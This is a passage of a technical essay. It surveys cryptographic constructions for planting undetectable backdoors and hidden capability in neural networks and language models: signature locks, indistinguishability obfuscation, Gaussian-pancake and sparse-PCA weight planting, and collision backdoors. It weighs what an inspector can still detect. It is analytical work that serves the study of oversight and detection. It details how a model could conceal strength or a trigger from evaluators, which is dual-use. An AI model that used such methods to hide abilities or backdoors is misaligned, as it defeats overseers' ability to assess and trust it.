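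Some locks fail on both counts once the inspector can read them. In one of Srivastava's constructions, the input has two parts, x and π, and the lock opens when f(π) = x. Here f is a one-way function with a trapdoor, an extra piece of information that makes it easy to reverse. The key holder starts with any x and uses the trapdoor to find a π that fits. A questioner who cannot compute f has no feasible way to find a matching pair. But anyone who can compute f, including an inspector who extracts it from the weights, can pick any π, compute x = f(π) and submit the pair. Srivastava acknowledges this limit. A signature check is safer because being able to run it does not help anyone produce a valid signature.

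### Locks with honest uses

An inspector that finds a signature check cannot conclude from it alone that the presenter is dishonest, because the check may be there to protect the model's owner. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) attaches signature checks to image classifiers, both as an attack and as protection for their owners. The protective versions let an owner prove that a copied model is theirs, trace which customer leaked it, or restrict its use to people who have a key.

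The version that restricts use comes closest to hidden strength. A user submits a signing key along with a batch of images. The system turns part of the first image into a message, signs it with the user's key and checks the signature. If the check fails, the system swaps the top class's score with that of a class chosen by a scrambling function, so the answer is nearly always wrong. On CIFAR-10, an image set with ten classes, accuracy was 92.26 per cent with a valid key and 9.91 per cent without one. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it was 80.11 per cent with the key and 0.09 per cent without. Both low scores are about what guessing would achieve, even though the system still had its full ability.

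A trained classifier that does no better than guessing looks broken, so a presenter that wanted to look weak would need a subtler lock. Whenever the key was missing, it would have to play like a believable weak agent, as the password-locked models do. Ngo and colleagues also acknowledge that their schemes strictly require black-box access. The check is a separate block beside the classifier, so anyone who held the whole program could remove the check and use the classifier freely.

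The theorem about black-box access counts only the model's answers, not how long they take, but response time can also be evidence of a backdoor. In one tested attack, the classifier works normally until a valid signature, hidden in the least significant bits of the pixels, makes it give wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, the signature cut accuracy from 92.29 per cent to 0.80 per cent, while a signature with even one misplaced pixel had no effect. But reading the message and a long signature out of an ImageNet picture took up to 25.8 times as long as ordinary classification by the smallest network in the test. The timings cover only activated pictures, but the procedure looks for a signature in every picture, so ordinary ones should be slow too. An inspector who times the answers might therefore suspect a backdoor without reading the weights, though a faster check or a larger model would make the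 delay harder to see.

### What a low score is worth

A low score can mislead even when nobody has planted anything in the model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* reports that GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of the flaws of one common type on CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts. The first testers could not know how far their score lay below what the model could do, and there is still no principled method for telling when a tester has elicited a model's best performance.

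Mahran argues that more testing of this kind cannot expose an agent that imitates a weaker one exactly. The agent only has to see every distinction that its evaluator sees and know how a weaker agent would reply. He illustrates the problem with an "echo test", in which the evaluator sends an input and accepts any reply that it cannot distinguish from that input. He proves that no test the evaluator can grade reveals more about which inputs an agent can tell apart. Yet an evaluator that tried every input and treated failure as a sign of concealment would accuse every honestly weaker agent and miss any concealer that presented itself as the evaluator's equal.

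Weights that matched a weak model on every possible input would be weak, unless somebody altered them or gave the model better tools. Hidden strength must therefore show on at least one input, and an inspector that asked every possible question would in principle find it. With the signature lock, no efficient search can find that input, but the key holder can easily write it.

Questioning can therefore show that an agent has at least a certain strength, but never that it has no more. If the presenter's model loses a million trials, the inspector knows how it plays in similar situations when nobody supplies a key. To conclude that it cannot play better, the inspector has to assume that the presenter is not concealing anything, which is the point in dispute.

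## What inspection can read from obfuscated weights

An inspector with white-box access can find a signature lock because the check is a separate block in the network. To hide it, a presenter would have to rewrite the whole program so that it gives the same answers but its code no longer shows which part does what. Programmers do this informally, sometimes in contests. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) reprints the winner of a 1998 contest, a Morse code translator that looks like a page of random punctuation. Such tricks slow a reader down but guarantee nothing. The paper, which first appeared in 2001, defines what a guarantee would require and proves that the most attractive version is unattainable.

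### The black-box ideal

Ideally, the code of an obfuscated program would be no more useful than a sealed box that takes inputs and returns outputs. Barak and colleagues call this property a **virtual black box**. Their obfuscator O turns a program C into a program O(C) that computes the same function and is at most polynomially larger. For every efficient inspector A that reads O(C) and returns a yes-or-no verdict, there must also be an efficient questioner S that knows only C's size, can only query C, and says yes about equally often:

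|Pr[A says yes after reading O(C)] − Pr[S says yes after querying C]| is negligible.

With such obfuscation, the presenter in a bargain could hide a signature lock in a model, and the inspector could reach no verdict from the weights that it could not have reached by querying the model. Since no efficient questioner can tell the locked model from an honest one, white-box access would not help the inspector detect the lock.

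The ideal fails because one program can run another program's code. The proof uses two small programs that share two secret strings, α and β, of k random bits each. Program C returns β on input α and all zeros otherwise. Program D takes a program as input, runs it on α, and returns 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

Someone who can only query the two programs learns almost nothing. Each query to C has a 2⁻ᵏ chance of hitting α, and D returns 1 only for a program that maps α to β, which is just as hard to guess. So to them, C looks the same as a program Z that always returns zeros. An inspector who has the code can tell C and Z apart by running D on it. D returns 1 for C and 0 for Z, except in the rare case that β is all zeros. Scrambling the code doesn't prevent this, because D only needs to run it.

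Barak and colleagues combine C and D into a single program that no obfuscator can protect, adding an input bit that selects between them. If the program is a circuit, meaning a fixed network of logic gates, it accepts inputs of only one length, and its obfuscated code may be too long to feed back into it. A more elaborate version of D, which can test programs of any size, solves this problem.

The result also covers obfuscators that have unlimited running time or make occasional mistakes. Under assumptions such as the hardness of factoring, it extends to shallow circuits of threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a set level, so these circuits are a simple kind of neural network.

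The theorem gives an inspector little reason for optimism. It shows that some programs reveal a secret to anyone who has their code, but the paper describes its example as somewhat contrived. Nothing suggests that a game-playing agent is such a program, and the proof contains no method for reading an agent's weights.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal that their impossibility proof does not rule out. An indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) is an efficient randomized procedure that preserves what a program computes and meets one further condition. If two programs C₀ and C₁ have the same size and give the same output on every input, then for every efficient test A

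|Pr[A(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(iO(C₁)) = 1]| is negligible.

For example, one program might compute a² − b² and another (a + b)(a − b), which always gives the same answer. If the two programs are the same length, nobody can feasibly tell from the obfuscated version which formula the programmer wrote.

With unlimited computing time, iO would be easy, but achieving something similar efficiently is hard. The obfuscator could go through all programs of the same size in alphabetical order and output the first one that computes the same function as the original. Its output would depend only on the function and the size, so even an inspector with unlimited time would learn nothing else about the original.

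Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) conceals as much as any other obfuscator can, even though its definition guarantees nothing about two programs that differ on even one input. Suppose another obfuscator turns C into code of size q. Add idle gates to C until it also has size q. The padded C and the other obfuscator's code now have the same size and compute the same function, so they look alike after iO. Anyone who holds that code can run iO on it themselves, so the result can't teach them more than the code does. An inspector therefore learns no more from iO applied to the padded C than from the other obfuscator's code. According to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026), Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that iO and "best-possible" obfuscation are equivalent for efficient obfuscators.

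Obfuscation also removes marks that a trainer leaves in the weights that don't affect the model's behaviour. If a developer adds a watermark of this kind, the marked program and an unmarked copy of the same length compute the same function. Their obfuscated versions therefore look alike, and a procedure that found the watermark in one but not the other would break iO. The same reasoning applies to other traces of training, such as units that never switch on or unusual patterns in the weights. An inspector can rely only on differences in behaviour and size.

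### The assumptions behind iO

Cryptographers had no candidate for general programs until 2013, and the schemes that followed relied on hardness assumptions that their designers had invented for the purpose. Other cryptographers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, instead derived iO from four assumptions that researchers had introduced for other tasks, such as public-key encryption, and had studied for a decade or more:

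- **Learning with errors (LWE).** Someone publishes many random linear equations in a secret list of numbers, with a small error in each result. No efficient test can tell the results from random numbers. Without the errors, school algebra would recover the secret.
- **Learning parity with noise (LPN), over large fields.** Most of the equations are exactly right, but a few are off by a completely random amount. With 10,000 secret numbers, one equation in 100 might be wrong.
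- **A very simple pseudorandom generator.** Each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits, yet a seed of n bits yields n raised to some power above 1.
- **SXDH.** This assumption concerns two groups, sets of elements that can be multiplied, with a special map linking them. In either group, someone who sees gˣ and gʸ cannot feasibly tell gˣʸ from a random element.

The theorem assumes that the problems resist attackers whose running time grows like 2 to the power λᶜ, where λ measures the size of the problem and c is some constant above zero. This is a stronger assumption than ordinary security because such attackers are far more powerful than any efficient algorithm. The thesis *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Studied Assumptions* presents a later theorem by the same three researchers that does not use LWE and relies on a different assumption about groups.

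Nobody has proved any of these assumptions. The case for iO, like the case for much of public-key cryptography, now depends on problems that many people have tried and failed to solve. That case is weaker against an inspector with a large quantum computer, which could break the group assumptions in both theorems. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) lists several candidates meant to withstand quantum attackers. One from 2025 relies partly on Equivocal LWE, a new problem that researchers have had little time to attack.

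### Hiding a strong player

A model with hidden strength behaves differently from a weak one when given the key. The definition of iO covers only programs that give the same output on every input, so obfuscating a signature lock does not necessarily hide it. Barak and colleagues define a stronger kind of obfuscation that would hide it. Anybody who could tell two programs apart after this obfuscation could also find an input on which they differ, which for a signature lock means forging a signature. But Jain and colleagues obtain only iO from their assumptions, and with iO the presenter needs a different lock.

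Cryptographers have a standard argument for this situation, applied here to strength. Let Weak and Strong be two programs that play the same game, and let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches a 128-bit seed to 256 bits. For any 256-bit string y, define a program C_y that takes a game position x and an extra 128-bit field s:

C_y(x, s) = Strong(x) if G(s) = y, and Weak(x) otherwise.

We give Weak the same extra field, which it ignores, and add idle gates until it is as large as C_y. We then compare three ways of producing a model.

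- For the **honest model**, the presenter obfuscates the padded Weak.
- For the **keyless model**, the presenter draws y at random from all 256-bit strings and obfuscates C_y.
- For the **keyed model**, the presenter draws a seed s* at random, sets y = G(s*), obfuscates C_y and keeps s* secret.

The honest and keyless models look alike because of iO. G has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs among the 2²⁵⁶ strings of 256 bits, so a random y is an output of G with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸. If y is not an output, no seed opens the lock, so C_y contains all of Strong's code but never runs it, and plays exactly like Weak on every input.

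The keyless and keyed models differ only in where y comes from, and the generator G makes them look alike. If a test could tell them apart, someone with a 256-bit string of unknown origin could build C_y with that string as y, obfuscate the result, and run the test to learn whether the string came from G. The security of G rules this out.

Let ε₁ be the most that any efficient test can gain against the obfuscator, and ε₂ the most it can gain against the generator. An inspector's advantage in telling the honest model from the keyed one is at most

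ε₁ + ε₂ + 2⁻¹²⁸,

which is negligible. An inspector with an advantage of 0.2 would have to gain at least about 0.1 at one of the two steps, and so would have broken either iO or G.

If honest presenters release obfuscated, padded weak players, the keyed model meets the definition of undetectable hidden strength. The key is only 128 bits long and using it only requires copying it into the input, so the ability must come from the weights. The inspector may know everything except s*, including G, Weak, Strong and the whole procedure.

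The argument would fail if C_y compared s directly with a stored password, because some input would always open the lock and the program would never compute the same function as Weak. The generator makes it possible to build a lock that has no key but that nobody can tell apart from a lock that has one.

### From circuits to neural networks

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* makes essentially this argument for backdoors and extends it from circuits to neural networks. In its "honest obfuscated pipeline", a developer trains a network by any method, translates it into a circuit, applies iO, and translates the result back into a network. A dishonest developer does the same but adds a lock to the circuit before applying iO. By the paper's theorem for classifiers, no efficient inspector who sees every weight can tell the two networks apart, provided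 that one-way functions and iO exist.

The lock in this theorem requires both the secret seed and a valid signature on the input, which makes the backdoor non-replicable. The proof that nobody can detect it hardly changes, because if no seed produces y, no signature can open the lock.

The paper also explains why a hard logical puzzle cannot replace the generator. A dishonest developer might build in a formula that some combination of true and false values satisfies, while an honest one would use a formula that no combination satisfies. Distinguishing the two kinds is hard only in the sense that no efficient algorithm handles every formula. For any particular formula with a solution, a trivial test with that solution written into it detects the backdoor. The presenter therefore needs random puzzles that are hard on average, which a pseudorandom generator provides.

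Translating between networks and circuits introduces small errors because a circuit reads each input number to only k bits. If a network's output changes by at most L times the change in its input, rounding shifts the output by at most L/2ᵏ. With L = 100 and k = 30, the shift is less than one ten-millionth.

Converting the circuit back into a network is harder, because the bits of a number can jump when the number barely changes, while the new network's output must vary smoothly. The construction evaluates the circuit at 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of an n-number input and takes the median. The median is reliable because at least n + 2 of the copies lie safely away from the jumps. Ordinary training does not produce structure resembling this.

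In the classifier theorem, opening the lock produces one fixed answer. The result for circuits is more general because opening the lock can run any second circuit. The paper applies this to language models. The delivered program contains an honest model and a malicious one, and a hidden seed in the prompt switches to the malicious one. The paper does not discuss hidden strength, but the same proof covers it if a weak player replaces the honest model and a strong player replaces the malicious one.

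The language-model version has two gaps. First, it assumes a way to hide a message in a prompt. The paper's only example uses typing errors, with a correctly spelled word for 0 and a misspelled one for 1. Hiding a random 128-bit seed this way would require misspelling about 64 of 128 words, which a reader would notice. This gap matters little in a bargain, because an agent that writes its own prompts can include the seed openly if its rival doesn't see them. Second, the language-model lock has no signature, so a rival that recovered the seed could reuse it. The paper leaves non-replicability for language models to future work.

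The paper suggests two defences, adding noise to a classifier's inputs and having another language model correct the typing errors in a prompt. It says attackers will probably find ways round both. A bank that runs a classifier on its own computers can still try them, but in a contest between agents the presenter controls its own inputs, so the inspector cannot clean them.

### What the size still shows

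The definition of iO applies only to programs of equal size. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors* states this condition, but its proof does not describe the padding needed to meet it. In the case of hidden strength, this padding burdens honest agents. Suppose Weak has 1 billion weights and Strong has 7 billion. A program that contains both has about 8 billion, so an honest weak agent would have to be padded to about eight times its size to look the same. Because a circuit evaluates all its gates on every input, the honest agent would also have to run the padding at every move.

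No one would add this overhead to a weak agent without a reason, such as a common standard that all developers release models of one fixed size. Without such a standard, a large obfuscated model that played badly would stand out. A presenter could reduce the overhead by making Weak a handicapped version of Strong, for instance one that ignores some of its opponent's threats. The program would then need only one player and a lock, but it would still be at least as large as a strong player.

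The model's size therefore gives the inspector a loose upper bound on its hidden strength. If the obfuscated model has N gates, then with the right key in its input it is an N-gate program playing at full hidden strength, so it cannot play better than the best possible N-gate player. This bound holds however the strength is hidden and does not depend on a hardness assumption. If the inspector also knows that every model had at most K gates before obfuscation, it can use K instead of N, which gives a much tighter bound because obfuscation makes programs larger.

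However, to turn a gate count into a ceiling on playing strength, the inspector has to know how well the best possible player of that size could do, and nobody can calculate this for any interesting contest. The inspector can look up the best known player of that size, but the presenter may have a better training method. The ceiling is therefore safe only if it is set well above the best known player, and a ceiling that high may be useless in a close contest.

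### The cost of obfuscating a model

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors* describes its constructions as "purely theoretical", and the size of the code that iO produces explains why. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* reports that one early line of constructions turned a program of size s into obfuscated code with size proportional to s^10.92, which later work reduced to s⁵. Even at s⁵, ignoring constant factors, a program with 1,000 operations grows to 10¹⁵. A program with 10 billion operations, one for each weight of a medium-sized language model, grows to 10⁵⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth.

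Long inputs add to the overhead. Security proofs for iO generally lose a factor that grows exponentially with input length, roughly because they treat the possible inputs one at a time. An input of 10,000 bits, or about 200 words of plain text, means losing a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. Suppose the underlying problem resists attacks of up to 2 to the power √λ steps, where λ is the security parameter. To absorb the loss, λ must be at least 10,000², or 100 million, whereas cryptographers normally use values in the hundreds or thousands.

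Newer constructions do much better in theory. Jain and Jin removed the exponential loss for pairs of programs with a short proof that they compute the same function. Ma, Dai and Shi then made the obfuscated program's size and running time nearly proportional to the size of the original program and the proof. It is unclear how much this helps a presenter who wants to hide strength. The proof would have to show that no seed produces y, and an arbitrary generator may have no short proof of that. A presenter might avoid this problem with a specially designed generator.

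Working software is further behind. *Implementing BP-Obfuscation Using Graph-Induced Encoding* (Halevi, Halevi et al., 2017) presents software for a simplified version of an early obfuscator. To make it feasible, the design omits a protection against attackers who give the same input bit different values at different points in the program's run. The software can therefore handle only programs that read each input bit once, whereas a neural network uses every input many times.

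The most prominent recent attempt, Diamond iO, replaces the compute-heavy repeated encryption in earlier lattice-based designs with simple matrix operations. Its overhead grows only linearly with input length, but its security depends on newer assumptions than those of Jain and colleagues. *Hello, World* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025), which presented the project, is subtitled "the first signs of practical iO", but the method is still a long way from obfuscating a model with billions of weights.

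An inspector needs to know how much computation obfuscation would have required when the presenter produced the weights, since more efficient methods developed later would not alter a copy the inspector already holds. If iO for a large model is infeasible today, an inspector can disregard this construction for today's weights, assuming the presenter has no secret and far better obfuscator. That assumption is less certain than a theorem, and inspectors will need to recheck it as the technology improves. It also does not rule out informal obfuscation, which takes little computation and may defeat a particular inspector even though no proof supports it.

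### Refusing obfuscated weights

Obfuscated weights are easy to recognise, so the inspector can refuse to accept them as evidence that an agent is weak. This would work even if iO required little computation.

Refusing obfuscated weights also turns away honest presenters with secrets to protect. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors* gives another reason they might obfuscate. A developer that could safely release obfuscated weights would no longer have to answer every user's queries on its own machines. The paper compares obfuscating a model to how Microsoft distributes Office as machine code without the source.

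Developers would have the most reason to obfuscate if obfuscation could reach the black-box ideal, but no obfuscator can do that for all programs. iO gives a model the best protection any obfuscator could, but nobody can say in general how much protection that is. Obfuscation also doesn't stop attacks that need only queries, such as testing whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Honest presenters therefore have a reason to obfuscate, but perhaps not one strong enough to make obfuscation normal among agents that want their rivals to believe them.

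An inspector that tests an obfuscated model can get a lower bound on its strength from how well it plays and a loose upper bound from its size. The weights give no evidence of where its strength falls between those bounds. How the inspector should treat the presenter depends on how many honest agents would have obfuscated in the same position, which is a question about the bargain.

The rule must also cover parts of a model. A presenter could leave most of a network readable and obfuscate one block, claiming that it holds a licence check or a trade secret. If the block is large enough to contain a strong player, the inspector is no better off than if the whole model were obfuscated. The inspector should accept an unreadable block only if it is too small to matter or if removing it leaves an agent that the presenter is willing to be bound to. Even under a strict rule, the inspector will catch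 only weights that look unusual, and a presenter may be able to plant a secret in weights that look ordinarily trained.

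## Secrets planted in ordinary-looking weights

A presenter could keep its weights from looking unusual by planting a secret where honest weights are already random. Training starts from random numbers, and some designs never change those numbers in part of the network. An inspector expects no pattern there. If the presenter can choose these numbers to suit a secret and still have them pass for random, it can train the rest of the network honestly, and the finished weights will look ordinary.

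Cryptographers have proved that secrets can be planted undetectably in the weights of certain kinds of network, in one case even when the inspector has unlimited computing power. These secrets give their holder some control over the model's outputs. An inspector in a bargain also needs to know whether such a secret could hide an ability.

### A secret direction in random features

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* proves its white-box results for classifiers with two layers of weights. The developer draws the first layer at random, so each unit computes a random "feature" of the input. Training adjusts only the second layer, which computes a weighted sum of the features.

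In one popular version, random Fourier features, each unit has a list of weights g, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a random shift b between 0 and 1. For an input x, the unit outputs

cos(2π(g·x + b)),

where g·x is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. The classifier answers +1 if the weighted sum of these cosines is positive and −1 if it is negative.

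A cosine changes sign when its argument moves by half a turn. Suppose g·x + b is 0.1, so the unit outputs cos(2π × 0.1), or about 0.81. A change to the input that adds 3.5 turns gives cos(2π × 3.6), or about −0.81. Suppose also that some list of numbers ω makes g·ω very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 3.5 or −1.5, in every unit. Adding ω to any input then flips the sign of every feature and therefore of their weighted sum. In the loan example, the key holder adds ω to a refused application and the classifier approves it, unless the application was so close to the borderline that small errors matter.

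Honest random weights would not normally line up with any ω in this way, so the presenter picks ω first and draws the weights to match. The weights bunch at half-integers along the direction of ω and look normal in every other direction. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes" because its points fall into thin parallel layers. The layers are obvious to anyone who knows the direction, but an inspector without it has to search a space with as many dimensions as the input has numbers.

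The key can also be sparse, so that it changes only a few of the inputs, perhaps 100 out of 10,000. A sparser key is less secure because it relies on a lattice problem in fewer dimensions, which is easier to solve.

### Turning a detector into a solver

The proof that no efficient inspector can find the pancakes assumes that Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE) is hard. CLWE is a version of learning with errors (LWE), one of the assumptions behind iO, that uses normally distributed coefficients instead of whole numbers. Each published vector y comes with the fractional part of γ(y·s) + e, where s is a secret direction, γ is a scaling factor and e is a small error. The task is to tell these fractions from random numbers between 0 and 1. Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang showed that this is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in arbitrary lattices, a problem that underlies much of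 the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. Keeping only the vectors whose fraction is close to ½ leaves the pancakes.

Suppose an inspector had an efficient test that told backdoored classifiers from honest ones with an advantage of 0.2. Somebody with a pile of vectors of unknown origin, either normal or pancakes, could then find out which they were:

1. Use the vectors as the first layer of a network and draw the shifts at random.
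2. Train the second layer on ordinary data in the ordinary way.
3. Run the inspector's test on the result.

This produces exactly the honest distribution of classifiers if the vectors are normal, and exactly the backdoored one if they are pancakes. The test therefore distinguishes the two kinds of vectors with the same advantage of 0.2. Since training is efficient, the whole procedure efficiently solves a problem assumed to have no efficient solution.

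The argument's only assumption about the second layer is that it can be trained efficiently, so it also applies to training methods designed to make classifiers resist small changes to the input. It holds even if the inspector has the training data and the supposed random draws, because the person running the procedure has both. Even if the presenter proved that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, the backdoor would still be there unless somebody had also verified the random numbers.

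This concealment ends once a rival sees an input both before and after activation. The key holder adds the same ω to every input, so the rival can subtract one version from the other to get ω. The signature lock does not have this weakness, but an inspector can see the lock in the weights. The 2022 paper leaves open whether a backdoor for a natural training method can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

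### The same idea in a ReLU network

The paper sketches a second construction to show that the approach doesn't depend on cosines. Here each unit outputs g·x if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU that is common in modern networks. The classifier averages these outputs and returns +1 if the average exceeds a threshold.

Honest weights have variance 1 in every direction. The presenter instead draws weights with variance 1 + θ along one secret direction ν, which involves only a few of the inputs. To activate the backdoor, it adds λν to the input, where λ sets the size of the change. The units' sums then vary more widely, which raises the average output because ReLU sets negative sums to zero. If the sums have standard deviation σ, the average output is σ/√(2π).

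For an ordinary input of length 1, σ is about 1 and the average is about 0.40. If θ = 1, λ = 3 and the input has no component along ν, σ becomes √(1 + 9 × 2), or about 4.4, and the average rises to about 1.74, which pushes the classifier's answer to +1. The backdoor can turn −1 into +1 but not the reverse.

To detect this backdoor, an inspector would have to solve Sparse PCA, the problem of deciding whether a collection of random vectors is slightly more spread out along some unknown direction with few non-zero entries. Evidence that this is hard comes from the planted clique problem. Take n people, flip a coin for each pair to decide whether they know each other, and then perhaps pick k people and make them all know one another. No one knows an efficient way to tell whether that last step happened when k is much smaller than √n, which is 100 for 10,000 people, and the planted clique conjecture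 is that no efficient way exists. This is a different kind of assumption from the hardness of lattice problems, so a breakthrough against one backdoor need not affect the other.

In the numerical example, however, the secret accounts for little of the effect. Adding a change of length 3 to the input of an honest network would raise the average to about 1.26, simply because it makes the input longer. A useful threshold has to lie near the ordinary average of 0.40, so the honest network would cross it too.

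The Fourier-feature backdoor has a similar defect, which Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to Bogdanov and colleagues. An outsider without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than those the key provides. The backdoor is still provably undetectable, but it gives the presenter no real advantage over anyone else with the weights. A definition of a backdoor therefore has to cover what the key adds, as well as whether an inspector can find the backdoor.

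### A direction that the first layer cancels

At the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues published a backdoor with a provable advantage of this kind. It applies to deep networks that meet three conditions.

- **The first layer is random, frozen and compressing.** It is a matrix of independent normal weights that turns n input numbers into a smaller number m, and training never changes it.
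- **The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz.** They may stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by bounded factors, so points that are close together stay close and points that are far apart stay apart.
- **The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range**, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

Each condition has some precedent in practice. Engineers use random compressing matrices to shrink data before processing it, because these matrices roughly preserve the distances between data points. Some developers limit how far layers can stretch distances to make networks more robust. And computers store data to finite precision.

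The secret is a pattern of plus and minus signs that makes a unit's weights cancel. For example, if a unit has weights 0.9, 0.4, 1.1 and 0.6, then 0.9 − 0.4 − 1.1 + 0.6 = 0, so adding 1 to the first and fourth inputs and subtracting 1 from the second and third doesn't change the unit's output. With four weights, anyone can find such a pattern by trying all 16 combinations of signs. With 100 units of 10,000 weights each, the same pattern has to work for every unit, and there are 2^10,000 patterns to try.

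The whole-number condition matters because without it, anyone could easily find a change that the first layer cancels. If inputs could be arbitrary real numbers, this would only require solving 100 linear equations in 10,000 unknowns, which is routine.

The presenter avoids the search by choosing the secret before the weights. It picks a random pattern z of plus and minus ones, then draws the first layer's weights from the normal distribution, subject to the condition that every unit's weighted sum of z is close to zero. It trains the remaining layers as usual. It can then change any input x to x + z with almost no effect on the model's output. Two different inputs with nearly the same output are called a "collision". The secret still works after the later layers are trained, because they can amplify the small difference left by the first layer only by a bounded factor.

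### Why honest weights look the same

Bogdanov and colleagues can hide this secret even from an inspector with unlimited computing power because honest first layers also contain sign patterns that make every unit's sum small. For a random pattern, each unit's sum is typically about √n in size. For small κ, the chance that a given sum is at most κ√n in size is roughly κ, so the chance that all m sums are is roughly κ^m. There are 2^n patterns, so an honest layer should contain at least one that works as long as κ is at least about 2^(−n/m). The presenter plants its pattern at about this level, where honest layers also have patterns that nobody can find.

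Planting still leaves a slight bias. Honest matrices contain varying numbers of these patterns by chance, and planting favors matrices with more of them, in exact proportion to their number. If every matrix had the same number of patterns, the honest and planted distributions would be identical. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number varies little when m is much smaller than n, which gives a total variation distance between the two distributions of order √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor.

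The advantage of holding the key is a ratio. The top is the smallest difference in outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve between any two inputs, and the bottom is the largest difference the key holder ever gets between x and x + z. Assuming that LWE is hard, the ratio is at least of order

2^(n/m) / (√(nm) × β),

up to logarithmic factors, where β measures how unevenly the later layers stretch distances.

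With n = 10,000 inputs and m = 100 units, ignoring constants and logarithms, the distance is √(100/10,000) = 0.1. Before division by β, the key holder's collisions are closer than anyone else's by a factor of 2^(n/m)/√(nm), which is about 10^30/1,000 = 10^27.

This last factor can be large. The paper's networks use a "leaky" version of ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. With the usual constant of 0.01, the guaranteed advantage shrinks by a factor of up to 100 per layer. A network ten layers deep would keep an advantage of about 10^7, and at 14 layers the theorem would no longer guarantee any advantage. These are worst-case figures, and the true advantage may be much greater.

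### How much the inspector can still see

A distance of 0.1 is far from negligible, and the efficient test that nearly attains it is simple. The inspector adds up the squares of all the weights in the first layer. The example has a million weights with variance 1, so the sum for an honest layer is about 1,000,000. Planting flattens each unit's weights along the direction of z, which removes about 1 from each unit's total, so the sum for a planted layer is about 999,900.

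The sum varies by about 1,400 from one honest layer to the next, so a shortfall of 100 is hard to see. An inspector that flags every layer below 999,950 would flag about 51.4 per cent of planted layers and 48.6 per cent of honest ones, an advantage of roughly 0.03, which is almost useless for judging a single model. But if a presenter supplied about 800 models, each with its own planted layer, the average shortfall would be about two standard deviations. If the distance between the distributions of honest and planted layers were negligible, no feasible number of models would help.

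A presenter can make the collisions closer by giving up statistical concealment. In small tests with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 units, Bogdanov and colleagues planted patterns that the first layer shrank to a length between 1.6 × 10^-10 and 3.3 × 10^-10. Three search algorithms without the key reached 0.03 at best. The key holder's advantage was therefore a factor of over 100 million, while 2^(n/m) is at most about 1,000 in these tests.

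The tests go beyond what the theory covers because honest layers of that size contain no pattern that cancels so precisely. An inspector with unlimited time could therefore recognise the planted layers. The researchers think it plausible that no efficient inspector could, but have not proved it. A standard check for normally distributed weights found nothing odd. Too precise a cancellation would also let LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, find the secret, at least in small networks.

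They also built a working example with Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothes. The network turned each 784-pixel picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. They chose embeddings because a classifier with ten outputs would probably have to compress its data again in a later layer, which the second condition forbids. A simple classifier using the embeddings labelled about 89 per cent of test pictures correctly, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models. They then used the key to alter a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than the embedding of another ankle boot was.

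This shows that a useful network can meet the conditions, but the theorem guarantees little concealment at this size. The first layer had 256 units, so √(m/n) is about 0.57, which is too large to guarantee much, and 2^(n/m) is only about 8, far below the √(nm) of 448 in the formula's denominator. Bogdanov and colleagues present the example as a proof of concept and leave the exact distance for such sizes to future work.

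### Image classifiers in current use

Two papers from May 2026 extend the Sparse PCA approach to standard image classifiers, whose weights come from training and follow no known distribution. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) report that their trigger succeeded more than 93 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, while ordinary accuracy fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. They prove that the backdoor is undetectable if Sparse PCA is hard and the original classifier's answers are clear-cut enough not to change when some random noise is added to its weights.

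In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) report triggers that fooled backdoored networks in 85 to 100 per cent of cases on four image datasets. They conjecture, but do not prove, that detection is infeasible in practice. The same triggers fooled the unaltered networks in 0 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on the test, so in some tests the backdoor added very little.

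The proof by Choudhary and colleagues depends on comparing the backdoored model with a copy of the honest model that has noise added to its weights. Eggen and colleagues object that this copy is no longer a naturally trained model. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate the objection and reply that the noisy copy gives the same answers as the original, so a sound detector would have to pass it as clean. That requirement is fair for a website that screens models for backdoors, but an inspector in a bargain can be stricter. If honest weak agents don't add noise to their weights, the inspector can ask why this one did, just as it can refuse obfuscated weights.

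The guarantee also depends on the strength of the assumption. Eggen and colleagues note that in the 2022 ReLU construction, the inspector's advantage shrinks towards zero as the network grows, but not fast enough to be negligible in the cryptographic sense. The guarantee of Choudhary and colleagues has the same form, so it gives no specific bound on the advantage for a network of a given size.

### Controlling an output and holding a skill

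None of these backdoors meets the definition of undetectable hidden strength, which requires the key to turn a weak player into a strong one.

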